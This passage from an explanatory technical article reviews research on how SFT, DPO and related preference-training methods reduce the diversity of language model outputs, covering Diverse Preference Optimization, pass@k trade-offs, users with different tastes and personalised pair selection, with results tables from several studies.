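*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among responses to the same prompt and between responses to different prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that the entropy of responses, a measure of their randomness, fell continuously during this training.

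*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 after each stage of training to find out which stage reduces variety. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between the vectors. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

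| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With long reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Without long reasoning | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT removed the most variety, especially in the reasoning version, whose SFT data came from only two teacher models. DPO removed little more from that version, perhaps because little was left. In the version without long reasoning, DPO removed over a third of the variety that remained after SFT. The models that skipped both stages kept almost all their variety but were much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for the reasoning version.

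Variety fell more in meaning than in wording. When prompted for short stories, the reasoning version used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but its stories were much more alike. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model had as much variety as 6.9 entirely different ones, while 16 from either fully trained version had as much as about 2.6. An LLM judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

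Different models may also have become more alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported strong similarity between answers to open-ended prompts, both within and across models. In its best-known example, many models' metaphors for time fell into just two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this description, finding one dominant image and many rarer ones in answers to the same prompt. It also criticises the original paper's baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Even when two answers to the same prompt express different ideas, they exceed the original paper's threshold for convergence in 20% to 32% of cases, so part of the measured similarity comes simply from answering the same question. The reanalysis does not settle whether models are converging.

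### Whether pair selection is responsible

None of these measurements isolates the effect of pairing the best response with the worst. For example, the pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from a large and a small Qwen model, without selection by score.

Preference training can make a policy's responses less varied even when the pairs don't favour one kind of good answer over another. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. More than 10% of the names were "Astrid". For DPO, they used correctly formatted responses as chosen and incorrectly formatted ones as rejected, so they did not deliberately favour any names or cities.

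Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety as the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted responses. The ratio fell from 24.1% to 20.4% after DPO on a fixed dataset and to 8.5% after online DPO. The first drop is misleading because only 46% of the original model's 10,000 responses had the right format, compared with 99% after DPO, and a larger sample naturally contains more repeats. The average number of different values per attribute rose from about 1,100 to 2,000. Online DPO did reduce variety, producing only about 850 different values from more than twice as many valid responses as the original model. Lanchantin and colleagues note that online training is prone to this because a less varied policy also produces less varied training data.

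In preliminary experiments for *DIVE* (2025), the variety of the trained model's responses depended more on the variety of the examples selected for preference training than on the variety of the whole pool of responses. Sampling at a higher temperature may therefore add little variety if the selection rule keeps picking the same kind of answer.

### One attempt and several attempts

Loss of variety can also reduce how many problems a model solves when it has several attempts at each. Suppose two models each solve 30% of problems on the first attempt. One has a 30% chance on every problem, so over eight attempts it solves $1-0.7^8 \approx 94\%$ of them. The other always solves the same 30% and always fails the rest, so it still solves only 30% after eight attempts.

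Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, compared SFT and DPO on long sums, such as adding and subtracting eight 8-digit numbers. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and trained on problems that it solved at most a quarter of the time. SFT imitated the correct solutions, while DPO paired a correct solution with a wrong one. One version of DPO chose the pairs at random. In the other, the model itself judged the solutions, and the best correct one was paired with the worst wrong one. The table shows the percentage of 200 test problems solved.

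| Training | One attempt | At least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 51.5 |
| SFT | 30.2 | 73.0 |
| DPO, random pairs | 29.6 | 60.5 |
| DPO, judge-selected pairs | 34.9 | 62.0 |
| Ranking loss plus SFT on the best solution | 39.8 | 77.5 |

With judge-selected pairs, DPO beat SFT by 4.8 points when the model had one attempt but trailed it by 11 points when the model had eight. DPO still improved on the untrained model on both measures, so it expanded what the model could solve, though by less than SFT did. Pairing the best response with the worst doesn't explain the shortfall, because random pairs did slightly worse with eight attempts.

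Hiss and colleagues also kept the version of each model that had the highest success rate on one attempt, which may have favoured versions with less varied responses. The trade-off did not appear in their GSM8K experiment, where the model trained only on problems it already solved every time. When a stronger model chose the best and worst correct solutions, DPO raised the success rate from 67.8% to 75.5% on one attempt and from 93.3% to 94.9% on eight. SFT barely changed either figure.

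The method in the last row of the table may be a remedy. It ranks all eight solutions and also imitates the best one. Without the imitation, success on eight attempts fell to 28%. Giving more weight to wider score gaps made almost no difference.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes which responses form a pair and leaves the DPO loss as it is. It pairs the most unusual of the good responses with the most ordinary of the bad ones:

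1. Sample N responses to a prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Take the range between the highest and lowest scores and choose a percentage of it, $\rho$. Responses within that distance of the highest score are candidates for the chosen response, and those within the same distance of the lowest score are candidates for the rejected one.
3. Measure how unusual each candidate is. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways: how improbable the response is under the policy, how rare its words are among the candidates, and an LLM's opinion.
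4. Pair the most unusual good candidate with the least unusual bad one, and train with DPO.

At $\rho = 0$, this method pairs the best response with the worst. In the bread example, the scores run from 9 to 2, so at a $\rho$ of 30%, either A or B can be chosen and only E can be rejected. If the policy is less likely to write B than A, B is chosen. At 50%, the mistaken response C also counts as good, and it is chosen if it is the least likely of the candidates.

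In the main experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. They sampled 100 lists for each of 5,000 training titles and scored them with ArmoRM. The table shows how many different words appeared in 16 lists, out of 80 possible, and how often ArmoRM scored the policy's list higher than one from the original model. DivPO used the policy's probabilities to identify unusual lists.

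| Training | Different words in 16 lists | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| SFT on the best list | 22.8 | 82.9 |
| DPO, best-vs-worst | 31.1 | 83.5 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7 |

DPO and DivPO started from the same pool and used the same loss, so the difference between them comes from how they select pairs. At a $\rho$ of 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the loss in quality as a 6.4% drop in the average score, but the win rate fell by nearly 16 points. Win rates stayed level only at a $\rho$ of 10%, where the gain in variety was about 10%. At 50%, ArmoRM rated the original model's lists higher than DivPO's.

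The gain was also smaller for complete stories. When the original model wrote stories from the word lists, the stories from DivPO's lists at 30% had 15% more distinct words than the stories from DPO's lists, and their average score was 2% lower.

In the task of inventing people, DivPO treated all correctly formatted responses as equally good. It paired unusual ones with common ones and added some ordinary pairs to teach the format. With online training, DivPO produced the right format in 99.8% of responses and scored 54.1% on the variety measure, compared with 8.5% for online DPO. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's variety score was more than six times as high. Training and testing used the same single prompt, which probably made the task easier.

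DivPO would not preserve style B in the earlier example. Because $\rho$ is a percentage of the score range, which there runs only from 7.0 to 7.1, A would still supply the chosen response and B the rejected one whenever both appeared. DivPO's two groups are meaningful only if the scores vary enough to separate good responses from bad ones, so also requiring a minimum gap in points would help.

Unusual responses can also be bad, so *DIVE* first removes responses that are extremely different from the rest, then selects a varied set from those that remain. This filter could discard excellent responses too.

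### People with different tastes

The other loss can occur even when the labels are accurate. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A reward model trained on their individual choices can learn this weak preference correctly, but it favours short answers in every set of samples. If the responses are otherwise equally good, best-vs-worst pairing produces the same one-sided data as the two-styles example.

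Training directly on people's labels exaggerates the majority's preference less, but still exaggerates it when $\beta$ is small. If 60% of users prefer short answers, the DPO formula multiplies the odds of a short answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. A policy that began by writing short and long answers equally often would end up writing 98% short ones at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and 69% at LLM-jp-4's value of 0.5. It would match the users' 60% only at a $\beta$ of 1.

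Such splits are common. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about length, format and how to read the prompt. Some datasets keep individual judgements rather than only the majority's choice, and PRISM also links people's ratings of conversations to information about who they are. Developers can use these records to check whether a close vote reflects random error or two groups with different tastes.

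A policy with one default style could still serve everyone if it changed style on request. Dierking and colleagues tested whether models do this, using questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, using SFT for all three, DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning for Llama.

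The models soon defaulted to the favoured side, even on topics absent from training. With further training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly prompted for it. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested value. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model made the problem worse.

This loss was partly reversible. After a short round of SFT on matching answers to values, Llama followed instructions to take either side on over 90% of new questions, up from almost none, and largely kept its default. The experiments deliberately used one-sided data, so they show what strong training pressure can do but don't measure how much real preference datasets reduce this ability.

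Dierking and colleagues also propose setting a target for how often each perspective should appear and penalising departures from it during training. They prove that the best policy under this objective changes how often each perspective appears but keeps the same distribution of responses within each one. If ordinary training would produce a 98-to-2 split and the target is 50-50, weighting the two splits equally gives about 87.5 to 12.5. In a preliminary test, the method moved a model closer to its target on one value while training rewarded a position on another.

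### Pairs for individual users

Developers can also keep best-vs-worst pairing and change the scorer to represent a particular user. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for 50 users with long writing histories. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the users' texts. For each training prompt, they added similar examples of the user's earlier writing and sampled ten responses. They scored each response by how much its wording overlapped with what the user had actually written.

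Their simplest rule pairs the highest-overlap response with the lowest-overlap one. A second version also prioritizes pairs the policy does not yet order correctly. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, on texts held back from training.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | News headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on users' texts | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
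| DPO, user's text over a random response | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by the policy's implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| DPO, best-vs-worst by overlap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| The same, favouring pairs not yet learned | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Nearly all the improvement came from scoring responses for the individual user, and the more complicated rule added little. Using the user's real text as the chosen response and a random model response as the rejected one worked badly, possibly because the policy could learn to tell human writing from model writing without learning anything about that user.

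The results are weakened by the use of word overlap in both the pair selection and the test. A response can share many words with a user's text without being what the user would prefer, and no users judged the results. The method also requires examples of each person's writing. Jin and colleagues warn that too much personalisation could reinforce narrow preferences and reduce people's exposure to other views.

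### When narrowing is wanted

Preference training is supposed to make some responses rare, because variety has no value when it consists of wrong answers to factual questions or compliance with dangerous requests. If a policy complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety came from eliminating wrong answers by repeating their measurement on correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it came from eliminating wrong programs. On mathematics problems 57% to 64% remained, and on IFEval 83%, so the models had also lost variety among their correct answers.

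Developers can therefore select pairs differently for different prompts. Pairing the best response with the worst makes sense when a prompt has a right answer and the scorer can recognise it, while DivPO suits stories and brainstorming better. For questions of taste, developers need to know whose preferences the scores represent.

Even on factual questions, narrowing the range of responses helps only if the policy settles on the right answer. On TruthfulQA, every model that Karouzos and colleagues tested did worse with the most frequent of 16 answers than with a single answer. The models tended to repeat common misconceptions related to the questions, so sampling more answers made a misconception more likely to be selected as the most frequent answer.
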